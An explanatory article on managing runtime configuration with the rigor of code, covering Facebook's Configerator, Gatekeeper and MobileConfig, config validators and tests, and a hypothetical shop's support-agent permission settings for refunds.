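# Managing Runtime Configuration with the Same Rigor as Code

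## What is runtime configuration, and what would it mean to treat it like code?

Runtime configuration, or config, is the set of values that a running program reads to decide how to behave. An online shop's web server might read one value for the number of connections it may hold open and another for the share of customers who see the new checkout page. Someone with the right access can change either value in seconds, without restarting the server or installing new code. Config-as-code is the practice of keeping those values in version control (software that stores every past version of a program's files) and putting each change through automatic checks, review and a staged rollout, as programmers already do with code. Companies that run large internet services have the most reason to do this, because at some of them config changes outnumber code changes many times over, and a wrong value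 can take a service down just as a wrong line of code can.

### Code, config and feature flags

The distinction between code and configuration is useful but hard to define. *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter from Google's workbook for the engineers who keep its services running, divides a system into the software, the data it works on and the configuration, but notes that these overlap in practice, since many systems accept config written in a programming language. The difference that matters for safety is how a change takes effect. A code change has to be built into a program that machines can run, and that program then has to be installed on every machine. A config change skips both steps because the program already running picks up the new value.

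(Some config doesn't work this way. In the older, static style, a program loads its settings when it starts and keeps them until someone restarts it. All Things Distributed's *Continuous Configuration at the Speed of Sound* (2021), a post on the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels, contrasts this with dynamic config, where the program keeps polling a separate system for new values. Runtime config is the dynamic kind.)

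Some of these values control how a program runs, such as its connection limits, throttling, and level of log detail. Others determine what each user gets. For example, Facebook's servers check config to decide whether a user sees text in English or Portuguese. *Location-Aware Distribution*, a Facebook engineering post on how these values are distributed, puts the number of such checks in the trillions.

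A feature flag is a config value that switches a piece of behaviour on or off, often for chosen users or a percentage of them. An "if" statement in the code runs the new version when the flag is on and the old version when it is off. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags by how long they live and how often the on-or-off decision changes. A flag that hides unfinished work should last a week or two. One that splits users into groups for an experiment lasts hours or weeks, long enough to produce meaningful results. Operators keep a few "kill switches" almost indefinitely to shut off resource-heavy features when the system is under strain, and a flag that reserves features for paying customers may live for years. Hodgson advises managing these kinds of flags differently, even when the same system controls them all.

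Deploying code, which means getting it onto the machines, used to release the feature to users at the same time. Flags separate the two, so the release can come much later. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Meta (called Facebook until 2021) uses to control its phone apps, using the example of an imaginary developer, Alice, who wants to test a new button. She ships the button's code in an ordinary app release with its flag set to false for everyone, so the button is on people's phones but hidden. Then she turns the flag on for 0.01% of users and uses other config values to vary the button's colour and size between groups. If the app crashes on an old version of Android, she turns the flag off for those users, ships a fix in a new release, and turns the flag on again only for some of the people who have that release. After months of testing, she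 finds that the button hurts the business and deletes it, before most users have ever seen it.

*The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) reports that Instagram often left new code running unseen for up to six months before officially releasing the feature. Amazon's cloud services often run in production for a short list of internal users and partners before they launch. All Things Distributed describes the launch as a config change that opens the service to every account.

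New code often first reaches users when somebody edits a config value. A company that tests code thoroughly before deploying it but lets anyone flip the flag has no safeguard at that point.

### What "the same rigor" demands

The phrase comes from a one-day meeting in July 2015, when ten companies, Google, Microsoft and Netflix among them, sent people to Facebook's campus to compare notes on releasing software quickly. Many of them told Parnin and colleagues that their code changes went through rigorous testing and analysis, but that they often lacked the tools to examine config changes "with the same rigor". For code, that rigor comes down to roughly five things:

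1. A recorded author and history. Version control keeps each past version of a file together with who changed it and when.
2. Automatic checks. Automated tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer, on every change, whether or not anyone remembers to start them. The nearest thing for config is a program that rejects a value of the wrong type or outside its allowed range.
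3. A second reader. In code review, another engineer reads the change and approves it before it goes any further.
4. A staged rollout, so that a few machines or users get the change before the rest do. A canary is a trial of this sort with a comparison built in: the team turns the change on for, say, a random 1% of users and watches how they fare against the unchanged 99%.
5. A quick way back. Rollback means returning to the previous version, which is usually faster and safer than writing a fix while the service is down.

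Several of these take little work. Google points out in the companion chapter, *Configuration Specifics*, that checking config into version control gives a team a record of who changed what, an easy way to return to an earlier version, and a place to review changes. Automatic checks and staged rollouts take much more engineering.

Google adds the requirement that a system should automatically undo a change, or at least stop spreading it, if the change might make operators lose control of the system. This matters more for config than for most code. A bad firewall rule, for instance, can lock administrators out of the machine they need to repair. Google's example is changing a monitor's resolution. The desktop counts down and returns to the old setting unless the user confirms the new one, because a user with a black screen can't click "undo".

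The same rigor doesn't have to mean the same waiting time, or even the same steps in every case. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov et al., 2026) reports that every code and config change at Meta must pass one shared gate to enter production. The gate monitors measurements such as crashes and error rates while the change spreads, and can trigger a rollback. But simple services may skip the trial on a pre-production copy of the system to save time.

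### Why so much change now goes through config

The main reason to separate configuration from code is speed. In Amazon's early days, the shop was a single program of over a gigabyte that took more than a day to compile, and any change meant redeploying all of it. Splitting the program into separate services helped, but config still lived inside each service's code, so changing a limit or setting still required a redeployment or restart. Amazon then built a central config system, which All Things Distributed presents as the fix for that remaining delay.

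Phone apps add a harder constraint because users, not the company, decide when to install updates. Guo and colleagues report that 1% of the installed copies of Meta's largest Android app are versions more than 987 days old, and the oldest version still in use dates back almost seven years. Meta can still change the app's config without an update, because the app fetches the values from Meta's servers.

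Across Meta's apps, developers commit config changes about 15 times as often as code changes (a commit is one recorded change in version control). The largest app receives a little over 300 code changes a week, but on an average workday developers change more than 2,700 of its config values in production. They also make over 110 changes a day to config schemas, which formally define the fields a config may contain and their types. The Android version alone has 26,770 parameters, and more than 3,000 people have edited the app's configs over its lifetime.

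Less is new than you might think from these numbers. Two-thirds of the parameters belong to feature rollouts and A/B tests, and 69% of those in the Android app are plain yes-or-no values. Widening a feature from 0.01% of users to 1% and then to 10% takes several config edits but no new ideas. The ratio does show how many separate chances people have to make a mistake, and most of those chances are tiny edits.

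In 2015, thousands of engineers at Facebook (now Meta) were already changing the site's configuration thousands of times a day, according to The Morning Paper's *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), a summary of the company's own research paper. More than 99% of Meta's thousands of services now get their runtime config from Configerator, the company's central config system. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a post by an engineer on the Configerator team, reports that updates reach over a million servers in seconds and that, at peak, several sets of changes are made every second, including automated edits. Netflix's representative at a 2015 meeting gave a figure of 60,000 config changes a day. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one company may count commits while another counts each changed value.

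It isn't clear how risky a typical config change is. All Things Distributed reports, from Amazon's internal reviews of its failures, that config changes cause outages "at about the same rate" as code changes. If that means the same rate per change, a config change is as risky as a code change. If it means a similar number of outages in total, and Amazon's ratio of config to code changes is anything like Meta's, then a single config change is much safer than a single code change, and config causes as many outages only because it changes more often. The post doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. Google finds that config changes tend to become the main cause of outages in a system over time, which fits either reading.

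Config nonetheless got looser treatment for a long time, partly because the tools for catching programmers' mistakes were built around code. A compiler rejects invalid code and tests catch most other errors, but most config was free-form text that nothing tested. Config also tended to belong to an operations team or a system administrator, who changed values by hand on live servers as routine maintenance, with no release process. *Database configuration* (Needham, 2010) quotes Jez Humble and David Farley's book on continuous delivery, which calls it an "enduring myth" that changing config is less risky than changing source code. Needham had seen this myth in firms that tested every change to code and config files but let people edit config in a database with no process at all. Five years later, Netflix still had no system for tracking or reviewing its 60,000 daily changes, and its representative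 told the meeting that the company often caused its own problems.

One argument against this rigor is that it takes time. If a second person spent five minutes on each of those 2,700 daily changes to Meta's largest app, the reading alone would take 225 hours a day, though reviewing several values together would reduce that. A kill switch that needs a day of approvals is also useless. Any process that gives config the same rigor as code has to preserve the speed that led people to use config in the first place.

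### A one-word change

The same tension exists in a newer kind of config, the permission settings for agents. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as programs, files or outside services. A permission setting determines whether the agent may use a tool freely, must ask a person first, or may not use it at all.

Take an online shop whose support agent handles 10,000 conversations a day. About 5% of them, or 500, include a request for a refund. The agent has three tools. It can look up an order without asking anyone, but it needs a person's approval to send an email or to issue a refund, and no single refund may exceed $50. Real agent products each have their own format for this. The shop's looks like so:

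```
support_agent:
  read_order:      allow
  send_email:      ask
  issue_refund:    ask
  max_refund_usd:  50
```

Someone at the shop now proposes an edit:

```
-  issue_refund:    ask
+  issue_refund:    allow
```

It's easy to see why. If the agent proposes a refund every time a customer requests one, and each approval takes a minute, the approvals take up more than eight hours of somebody's day. The code that pays refunds is already running, so nobody is deploying anything. The edit is similar in form to Alice turning on her button, and someone with the right access could make it in seconds.

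In effect, it is a widening change, one that lets an agent do more. The reverse edit, from "allow" back to "ask", would be a narrowing change. With 500 refunds a day at the $50 ceiling, the agent could pay out $25,000 daily without human review. The total could be higher, because the ceiling applies to each refund and nothing in those lines limits how many refunds the agent issues. A $50 refund in every conversation would come to $500,000 a day. Rollback also works less well here than it did for the button, because restoring "ask" doesn't recover money already paid out.

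*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting changes to agents by impact before anyone evaluates them. A change's class would then determine how wide and how long its trial is, who must approve it, and who may reverse it. The paper's examples of high impact include changes to an agent's permissions for outside actions and changes to financial workflows. The shop's edit is both, so it would probably fall in the strictest class. But the examples are only illustrative, and the paper deals with updates that agents write for themselves, whereas a person proposes this edit. A shop that followed the scheme would still have to decide which changes belong in each class.

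The shop has to decide whether to put the one-word change through every step of a code release, some of them, or none.

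## How does a configuration change reach running servers at Facebook?

Facebook built Configerator so that a config change could go through the same checks as a code release and still reach every server within seconds. Chunqiang Tang and seven colleagues described the system in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, a paper from the SIGOPS operating-systems conference in October 2015. Meta still uses Configerator but has since rebuilt the part that delivers changes to the servers.

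Suppose the online shop with the support agent runs on Configerator, and somebody wants to raise the refund ceiling from $50 to $75. The support agent's software reads this number to stop the agent from proposing a larger refund, and the payment service reads it to reject any larger refund that arrives anyway.

### From a Python file to JSON

Every config starts from a schema. Facebook writes its schemas in Thrift, a language for describing data that programs written in many other languages can share. The shop's schema could be this short:

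```
struct RefundPolicy {
  1: string service;
  2: i32    max_refund_usd;
}
```

"i32" means a whole number, so an edit that set the ceiling to "seventy-five" would fail at once.

Python programs produce the values, even one as simple as the number 50. In the conference talk *Python as a configuration language*, Facebook engineer Pérez (2016) says this is because hand-edited files stop working once a company has many services whose settings depend on each other. In Python, the shop can keep the ceiling in one file and import it wherever it's needed.

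```
# refund_limit.py
MAX_REFUND_USD = 50

# support_agent.py
from refund_limit import MAX_REFUND_USD
export(RefundPolicy("support_agent", MAX_REFUND_USD))

# payments.py
from refund_limit import MAX_REFUND_USD
export(RefundPolicy("payments", MAX_REFUND_USD))
```

Configerator's compiler runs these programs and writes the results as JSON, a plain-text format of names and values that almost any language can read. The payment service's file would contain `{"service": "payments", "max_refund_usd": 50}`. Servers receive only the JSON, so a Python mistake that stops the program from running causes an error during compilation and never reaches production. The compiler also runs any validators developers have attached to the schema. The shop might have one that rejects a refund limit above $100.

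When the author changes 50 to 75 in `refund_limit.py`, the compiler has to rebuild two JSON files that the author hasn't opened. Configerator finds them by reading the import lines in the source, so nobody has to maintain a list of which configs depend on which. The rebuilt files go into version control as a single commit, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configurator*, part of a translated series on the paper. If people edited the files by hand, somebody would sooner or later raise the agent's ceiling and forget the payment service's, and customers would be promised refunds that the payment service then rejected.

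A one-line edit to a file that hundreds of others import can look harmless and still change hundreds of configs. Configerator stores both the Python and the generated JSON, which at least lets a reviewer see how far an edit spreads.

A second engineer then reviews the change. If it affects the website that users see, it also goes through automated tests in a sandbox, a copy of the system that serves no real users. Finally, the change runs as a canary on some of the live servers for about ten minutes.

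### The queue for the repository

Configerator stores everything in git, the most common version control system. Before an engineer can push a commit to the shared repository (the master copy of all the files), their own copy must include everything others have pushed. If a colleague has pushed something in the meantime, git rejects the push, and the engineer has to fetch the latest version and try again, even if the two edits are unrelated. This rule works well for small teams but badly when thousands of engineers share one repository, because someone has nearly always just pushed something.

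Facebook's fix was a service called the Landing Strip, which queues authors' changes and pushes them one at a time on their behalf. An author has to step in only when two edits conflict, for instance if a colleague has just changed the same refund ceiling to $60.

Even with the Landing Strip, commit throughput was limited. Committing one change took about five seconds, because many git operations slow down as a repository gains files and history. At that rate, the queue could handle 720 commits an hour, or about 17,000 a day. That was enough for the thousands of daily changes Facebook reported in 2015, but the margin was not large. Automated tools made 39% of the commits, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*.

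So Tang and colleagues were already splitting the repository into several smaller ones, each responsible for part of the config, that would still look like one set of files to users. They would have had to do this eventually, because at three changes a second, roughly Meta's current peak rate, a single queue running at the old speed would clear only one change in fifteen.

### From the repository to every server

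A program called the git tailer watches the repository for new commits and writes the changed JSON from each one to Zeus, the system that distributes config. Zeus is Facebook's modified version of ZooKeeper, open-source software that keeps a small amount of data identical across several machines.

Zeus sends changes down a tree with three levels:

1. At the top, one machine acts as leader. It first records the change on a few backup machines, its followers, so that the failure of one machine can't lose it.
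2. The leader then sends the change to the observers, of which there may be hundreds. Each observer holds a full, read-only copy of the data.
3. Every server runs a small helper program, the proxy, which picks an observer at random and connects to it. Applications on the server get their config from the proxy.

The tree spreads out the work so that no machine has to contact every server. If Facebook had 300 observers and 300,000 servers, the leader would send 300 copies of the new refund ceiling, and each observer would pass it on to about 1,000 servers.

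The proxy requests a config once and sets a "watch" on it, so that the observer notifies the proxy of any later change. This is a push model, unlike a pull model, in which each server would periodically check for changes.

Tang and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing push over pull. In a pull system, most checks find nothing new, and it's hard to decide how often to check. Each check would also have to list every config the server uses, and many of Facebook's servers use tens of thousands. If 300,000 servers each sent a list of 20,000 names, at 50 bytes a name, every five seconds, the requests would total 60 gigabytes a second, and nearly all of them would find no changes.

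Facebook's later work weakens the second reason. MobileConfig, its system for phone apps, uses pull. Each version of an app always needs the same list of configs, so the phone sends a short fingerprint of the list and the server uses it to look up the full list, as Guo and colleagues describe. Something similar might have worked for servers. The first reason is stronger, because some uses of config in data centres, such as moving traffic between regions when one is overloaded, need the new value immediately, and with pull, servers can only get it sooner by checking more often.

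The proxy also saves every config to the server's disk, where applications read it if the proxy crashes. The Morning Paper quotes the original paper's claim that this works even if git, Zeus and all the proxies fail together, as long as the config is already on the disk. The shop would keep paying refunds during such an outage.

But it would do so under the old rules. Facebook chose to let a server run on out-of-date config rather than stop, which is sensible for a page layout or a cache size but riskier when a change tightens a limit. If the shop cut its ceiling from $50 to $10 because somebody was exploiting it, a payment server that had lost its connection would keep approving refunds of up to $50 until it reconnected.

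Even when nothing fails, the servers don't all switch at the same instant. In 2015, Configerator guaranteed that every server would eventually get every update, in the same order. For a few seconds some servers have the new ceiling and some have the old one, so an agent on an updated server can propose a $70 refund to a payment server that still rejects anything over $50. The single commit doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the two files consistent only in git. Facebook leaves it to developers to make sure old and new values can coexist. The shop could raise the payment service's ceiling first and the agent's a minute later, but it would have to stop using one shared number for both.

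### Ten minutes of checking, fifteen seconds of delivery

Tang and colleagues measured how long each stage takes after an engineer saves a change.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Canary on live servers | about 10 minutes |
| Commit to the git repository | about 5 seconds |
| Git tailer fetches the commit | about 5 seconds |
| Zeus carries it to hundreds of thousands of servers | about 4.5 seconds |

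Delivery takes 14.5 of roughly 614 seconds, or a little over 2%. The true share is lower because that total leaves out the time a colleague spends reading the change, which could be minutes or hours.

Most authors would gain almost nothing from faster delivery, since doubling its speed would save them only seven seconds. Halving the canary would save five minutes but give less evidence about whether the change is safe. Teams that complain that config-as-code is slow are really complaining about the checks, so an emergency path has to shorten the checks to save a meaningful amount of time.

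Fast delivery also removes a safeguard that slow delivery provided by accident. An operator copying a bad file to servers by hand, one rack at a time, might notice the first few failing and stop. Zeus reaches servers on several continents within seconds, too fast for an operator to step in. According to @Scale, engineers using the current system can turn on a feature in seconds and expose a bug just as quickly.

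### Gatekeeper decides who gets what

Configerator delivers the same file to every server that subscribes to it. That works for a refund ceiling, but a new checkout page should reach some customers before others, and any server may have to handle any customer. For gradual rollouts like this, Facebook uses Gatekeeper, a feature-flag system that runs on top of Configerator.

Each feature has its own gate, which Facebook calls a project. When a user loads a page, the server evaluates the gate in two steps. First it checks conditions on the user, known as restraints, such as whether the person works at Facebook, which country they're in, what kind of phone they have or how many friends. If the user meets the conditions, the server applies a percentage, so that only some of the matching users get the feature. A gate for the shop's checkout page might look like this:

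```
function sees_new_checkout(user):
    if is_employee(user):
        return sample(user) < 1.00
    if country(user) == "Portugal" and app_version(user) >= 12:
        return sample(user) < 0.05
    return false

function sample(user):
    return (hash("new_checkout" + user.id) mod 10000) / 10000
```

All employees get the new page, and so do 5% of Portuguese customers with a recent version of the app. Everyone else gets the old one.

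The `sample` function needs to return the same number each time a given customer visits. If it picked a new random number on each visit, a customer could see the new page, click "back" and find the old one. Flag systems usually avoid this with a hash, a function that turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. Raising the percentage then adds customers without removing any. For example, a customer whose number is 0.037 sees the old page when the gate is at 1% and the new page when it is at 5% or 10%.

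(The hash should include the feature's name as well as the user's number. Otherwise the same unlucky 1% of customers would be first in line for every half-tested feature the shop ever built. The result is also only as stable as the conditions. Customer 4812 loses the new page on moving to Spain, whatever the hash comes to.)

At Facebook, a gate is part code and part config. Programmers write the restraints in PHP or C++, while the combinations of restraints and the percentages are config. By 2015, programmers had written hundreds of restraints, and engineers had assembled them into tens of thousands of projects. BestHub describes an editing page where people add restraints or adjust percentages, and the result goes into Configerator as JSON, which the server turns into a tree of yes-or-no tests. A gate can also look up a user in an outside data store when no existing restraint covers a condition.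 A team could then compute its own list of eligible users overnight and point the gate at it without waiting for a code release.

A typical launch goes through these stages:

1. the engineers who are building the feature
2. 1%, then 10%, then 100% of Facebook employees
3. 5% of the users in one region
4. 1%, then 10%, then 100% of all users

The launch therefore takes eight edits to the gate and no change to the feature's code. If each edit went through a ten-minute canary, the canaries would take 80 minutes in total and delivery would take under two. In practice, the launch takes as long as the team wants to watch each stage.

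This flexibility uses a lot of computing power. In 2015 Facebook's web servers evaluated billions of gates a second, and Gatekeeper took up what Tang and colleagues called a significant percentage of those servers' total processor time. Two billion checks a second over 200,000 servers would mean 10,000 a second on each. At that rate the order of the conditions matters, because a quick test that comes out false saves the server from running a slower one after it. Tang and colleagues thought the computing power was well spent because it let engineers try new features quickly, but they gave no figure for the benefit, and it would be hard to produce one.

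A gate returns only yes or no, so a single gate can't select among five wordings of a button in a test. Quick Experiment, a Facebook tool built on Gatekeeper, returns named values instead, according to a talk hosted by LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software.

### The companion tools

Three more tools cover cases that Configerator handles badly by itself. Sitevars gives the PHP code behind Facebook's website a simple way to read and set config values. PackageVessel delivers very large configs, such as machine-learning models of several gigabytes, by having servers pass pieces of the file to each other, as BitTorrent does. MobileConfig serves the phone apps and can take a setting's value from Gatekeeper or from an A/B test (@Scale, 2023).

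Under Configerator, a server program waits for its latest config before it starts. MobileConfig doesn't make apps wait, because according to Guo and colleagues, that would add about two and a half seconds to the opening of Meta's largest Android app, and the company's engineers work for months to save a few hundredths of a second. Instead, the app opens with the values it saved last time and fetches new ones in the background. It uses the new values for any config it hasn't read yet in that session and keeps the old values for the rest, so that a button, for example, doesn't change colour while someone is using the app.

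The approach works well for almost everything, since a median of 99.7% of the values the Android app reads match the server's current ones. But most values haven't changed lately, so that figure is a poor measure of how fast a new one spreads. After an engineer changed one setting, only 26% of reads returned the new value four hours later, and 85% a day later. The same edit would have reached Facebook's servers in seconds.

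### What has changed since 2015

Meta has replaced the Zeus tree with Location-Aware Distribution (LAD). According to Facebook's post on LAD, the ZooKeeper design had become a bottleneck by the time the company had millions of servers. ZooKeeper processes all writes in strict order on a single thread, so one popular update could delay the others while thousands of servers downloaded it at once. Large files also caused delays. Some configs had grown to 5 megabytes, and sending one to 2,000 servers means moving 10 gigabytes, which fills a 10-gigabit network connection for eight seconds. If such a file changed often, updates could take tens of seconds to arrive.

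In LAD, the servers do most of the distribution themselves. A machine called the distributor checks the data store for changes and arranges the subscribed proxies into a tree, in which each proxy receives updates from its parent and passes them to its children. The distributor first sends only a short notice that a config has changed. A proxy that needs the content requests it from its parent, which gets it from its own parent if it doesn't have the content yet. Servers that don't use the config aren't notified.

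Because the distributor no longer sends out the files, it can handle about 40,000 subscribers, up from 2,500. A million servers with one subscription each would therefore need 25 distributors instead of 400. Facebook designed LAD for files of up to 100 megabytes and aimed to keep delivery under five seconds, about the time Zeus took in 2015 with far fewer servers.

Facebook's *Containerizing ZooKeeper with Twine* still lists Configerator as a ZooKeeper user. This fits the plan for LAD, which separated storing config from distributing it, so ZooKeeper could presumably keep storing it.

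Configerator's ordering of updates seems to have become less strict. In 2015 it was meant to deliver updates to all of an application's servers in the same order, but in 2024 Guo and colleagues wrote that updates to different configs may reach different servers in different orders. They considered this harmless because each config should stand on its own, and values that depend on each other belong in a single config. They couldn't recall an outage from this cause in twelve years of Configerator. They build these systems but were relying on memory, not a count, though an outage at Facebook's scale is hard to forget. The possible difference in order is a reason for the shop to keep a shared ceiling in a single config that both programs read.

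Nearly all of Meta's services now depend on the system, and engineers also use it for jobs unrelated to product launches. sysdesign-wiki's *Configerator (Meta)* gives an example from January 2025. A service's owner can commit one line to Configerator to have Strobelight, Meta's tool for measuring where programs spend their time, collect data on the service continuously. Strobelight picks up the change on every machine.

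### What a smaller company can copy

Tang and colleagues say that their approach "matters for small systems as well", and some of it clearly does. A small company can have a schema, a validator, a git history and a second person to review changes without any of Facebook's infrastructure, and the compile step is a short script.

A simpler version of Gatekeeper can also work at a smaller scale. For a time, Instagram used a homemade one in which a gate was just a list of approved users and a release percentage. Its engineers found it simple and handy, and outgrew it only when they wanted features it couldn't easily support, such as targeting by location.

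Another of the paper's lessons is to put every kind of config on one common foundation, with specialised tools on top, because teams otherwise build many worse versions of the same thing. Facebook moved to Configerator after a long series of separate systems, and MobileConfig later replaced about a dozen older ones. The two cases aren't independent, since Tang and Thawan Kooburat worked on both papers. A company of thirty people may never have had a dozen config systems to merge, so the lesson is more useful as a warning to growing companies.

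The distribution tree is the easiest part to leave out. A company with 20 servers can have each one check for changes every few seconds. This avoids a problem Facebook reports with LAD, where engineers struggled to tell which machines an update had passed through.

The staged launch and the canary are harder to do without, but also harder to copy. Facebook can begin with 1% of its employees because it has tens of thousands of them. Its canary works in ten minutes because thousands of servers with live traffic produce many measurements in that time. The shop gets about 500 refund requests a day, or three or four every ten minutes, so a ten-minute canary on 1% of its traffic would most likely end before any refund request arrived. Even if the shop tried the new ceiling on a tenth of its conversations, it would take two days to see 100 requests.

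## What can automatic checks and reviewers catch before a change goes live?

Tang and colleagues studied three months of Facebook's most serious incidents and tied 16% of them to configuration. According to Continuous Delivery 2.0, they found three kinds of error. Some were simple mistakes, such as typos. Others were values that looked fine but caused problems under load, which are hard to predict. In the rest, the configuration was correct, but the new value made the program run code that already had a bug.

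One incident happened because engineers released a program and its config schema at different times. Suppose the shop makes the same mistake when it starts storing its refund ceiling in cents instead of dollars, so that 50 becomes 5000, and rewrites the payment service to match. The new value reaches every server in seconds, but the new code takes all afternoon to install. Until then, the old code reads 5000 as dollars and approves refunds of up to $5,000. A reviewer could check both edits and find nothing wrong with either. It is safer to add a new field, `max_refund_cents`, and fill in both fields until no running program reads the old one, which can then be deleted.

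Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* uses a larger sample, thousands of postmortems (the reports engineers write after an outage) from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new code triggered 37% of the outages, and config changes triggered 31%. The next most common trigger, a change in users' behaviour, accounted for 9%.

This doesn't mean that Facebook handled config twice as well as Google. Google counted what set off each outage over seven years, while Facebook looked only at its worst incidents over three months and asked whether config had played a part. Google also lists root causes separately, and config isn't among the top five. Software faults come first at 41%, then failures in the development process at 20%. So a config change can start an outage when the real fault is somewhere else, as in Facebook's cases of correct values and buggy code. (Google probably filed some plain bad values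 under "development process" too.)

Like Amazon's figures, neither count measures the risk of a single change. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) suggests that config changes may only seem dangerous because there are so many of them. If Google made 15 config changes for every code change, as Meta does, its figures would make a single config change about one-eighteenth as likely as a code change to trigger an outage.

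Incident counts also leave out mistakes that checks stopped. *An empirical study on configuration errors in commercial and open source systems* (2011) found that 38% to 54% of parameter mistakes clearly broke a format or other rule. But *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports, from experience with hundreds of incidents, that trivial mistakes such as typos rarely cause them. The paper attributes this to the review and validation that companies now require, so its incidents are the ones that got past those checks. A team that turned off its typo checker because its incident log showed no typos would soon have incidents caused by typos.

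### Checks that read only the values

The cheapest checks need only the config file. A parser, the program that reads the file's format, rejects a missing bracket in milliseconds, but it can't tell whether a well-formed file means what its author intended. (In older versions of YAML, a common config format, the country code for Norway, NO, turns into "false".)

A schema would catch the Norway error, because the field should contain text. But it would accept any whole number for the shop's ceiling, including −50 and 5,000,000. Schemas are weakest on yes-or-no values, the most common kind in Meta's Android app. Both values are legal, so the schema can't catch a wrong choice.

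Validators can go further, because programmers can write any rule they like. Here are two for the shop's agent:

```
def check_ceiling(c):
    if not 0 < c.max_refund_usd <= 100:
        reject("ceiling must be between $1 and $100")

def check_unapproved(c):
    if c.issue_refund == "allow" and c.max_refund_usd > 20:
        reject("refunds without approval may not exceed $20")
```

`check_ceiling` limits a single field. `check_unapproved` compares two fields, because a $50 ceiling is reasonable when a person approves each refund and less reasonable when nobody does.

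Suppose the shop has since let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 without asking. One afternoon the order database slows down, and an engineer stops the agent from looking up orders to reduce the load:

```
support_agent:
  read_order:      deny
  send_email:      ask
  issue_refund:    allow
  max_refund_usd:  20
```

This config passes both validators. The engineer changed only one line, and the change lets the agent do less, but the agent can now pay out money on orders it can't see. If it paid $20 to each of the 500 customers who ask for a refund every day, the shop would lose $10,000 a day, and more as other people noticed and asked too.

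The shop could add a third validator that rejects this combination, and probably would the next morning. Four fields make only six pairs, but the 26,770 parameters in Meta's Android app make about 358 million. Nearly all of those pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know which ones aren't. In the 2011 study, conflicts between values accounted for 12% to 30% of parameter mistakes. Between 22% and 57% of all configuration errors involved settings outside the system being studied, sometimes on a different machine, so a validator that reads one file can't catch them.

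Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* that large systems have hundreds or thousands of parameters and that even mature projects leave many individual parameters without validators. Each one may need rules for its type, range, meaning and relation to other parameters, and someone has to update the rules when the program changes.

Some bad values do no harm for months. Xu, Jin and colleagues found that many systems don't check their failure-handling settings at startup, because they don't need them yet. Suppose the shop's config gives the address of a backup approver for days when the usual one is away. If the address has a typo, nobody notices until the first such day. A validator could catch the typo by looking up the address as soon as someone edits it.

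### Running the program with the new value

Some mistakes show up only when the program runs. Programmers have plenty of tests to catch these, but the tests usually use values the programmers picked, which may differ from those on the live servers. Google notes that config, unlike code, often lives in an environment that nobody tests or even can test.

Sun and colleagues' solution is to run a project's existing tests with the values that are about to go live, as adapted tests they call ctests. Their tool changes each test to read its settings from a file the tester controls, and lists the settings the test uses. Some tests work only with particular values, so the tool removes from the list any setting that the test overwrites itself. It then tries other valid values for the remaining settings and removes any setting for which a valid value makes the test fail. The finished ctest should pass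 for any correct value of the settings left on its list. When someone proposes a change, only the ctests that list an edited setting have to run.

The researchers made 7,974 ctests this way from the test suites of five open-source systems, including ZooKeeper, which Facebook adapted to distribute its config. They then collected 64 failures that users had reported and made ctests from the tests that existed at the time of each failure. These caught 62 of the failures, or 97%. A team would probably catch fewer in practice. The automatic conversion alone caught 51, and catching the other 11 required the researchers to edit tests by hand for settings they already knew had caused a failure. Without that hindsight, 80% is a fairer estimate.

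Thirteen of the 64 failures came from valid values that exposed bugs. Validators can't catch these failures because nothing is wrong with the value, but the ctests caught 11 of them. In one case, turning on an authorization setting in Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, triggered a bug, but only when an operator refreshed a queue. The researchers also found 14 unreported bugs, 12 of them more than five years old.

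They also found undocumented limits. In the database HBase, a seemingly harmless reduction of a thread setting from 10 to 5 kept a web-server library inside HBase from starting, because the library needed six threads on that machine. That number varies by machine, so a validator with a fixed limit would be wrong on some machines.

Ctests did less well on errors that the researchers planted, missing 300 of 1,055. In about three-quarters of the misses, no test triggered the error's effect or measured it. For example, a negative value for one compression setting in HDFS, Hadoop's file system, makes the system compress data after every write and slows it badly. Ctests missed this error because HDFS had no test that measured speed. Ctests are therefore weak on performance problems, which are also hard to find by reading the configuration value.

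These tests can also raise alarms about good values. Sun and colleagues ran them on 92 config files from public Docker images, which package a program with its settings, and the tests flagged 85 values as wrong. But 76 were correct in their original images and failed only because the test machine lacked a certain file or address, or because the tests came from a newer version of the software. The researchers counted no false positives, since the values were wrong for the machine and version they tested. A team whose test machine differs from its live servers would consider such failures false alarms.

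Even after the researchers left out the slowest tests, testing a config file took an average of about two minutes for two of the systems, 37 minutes for HDFS and 48 minutes for HBase. The HDFS and HBase times are long waits for a change that would otherwise go live after a ten-minute canary.

Ctests don't cover one risk of runtime configuration. They set the new value before the test begins, but a live server changes it while running. Wang, Jia and Li (2023) cite bug reports in which changing a setting to a valid value on a running system caused crashes or wrong results. MySQL 8.0 lets operators change about 63% of its 981 settings while it is running. A test for this kind of error would have to start with the old value and switch to the new one partway through.

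### Asking a language model

A language model has read a lot of public documentation, so it may know rules that nobody on the team has written down. Lian and colleagues built a tool called Ciri to test this. Ciri sends the model a config file with some example files, labelled as good or bad, and any code it can find that uses the settings. It asks for a list of errors with reasons, repeats the question several times and keeps the most common answer. (It also rejects answers that contradict themselves, such as "no errors" followed by a list of errors.)

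The evaluation of Ciri used 51 of the 64 failures Sun and colleagues collected, leaving out the 13 caused by bugs in the code. The table compares Ciri with the other methods.

| Method | Config errors caught, of 51 | Code bugs caught, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Spellcheck, which checks value types | 3 | 0 |
| ConfMiner, which learns patterns from past config files | 27 | not reported |
| PCheck, which runs checking code on the deployed system | 41 | 0 |
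| Ctests, made automatically | 41 | 10 |
| Ctests, with some edited by hand | 51 | 11 |
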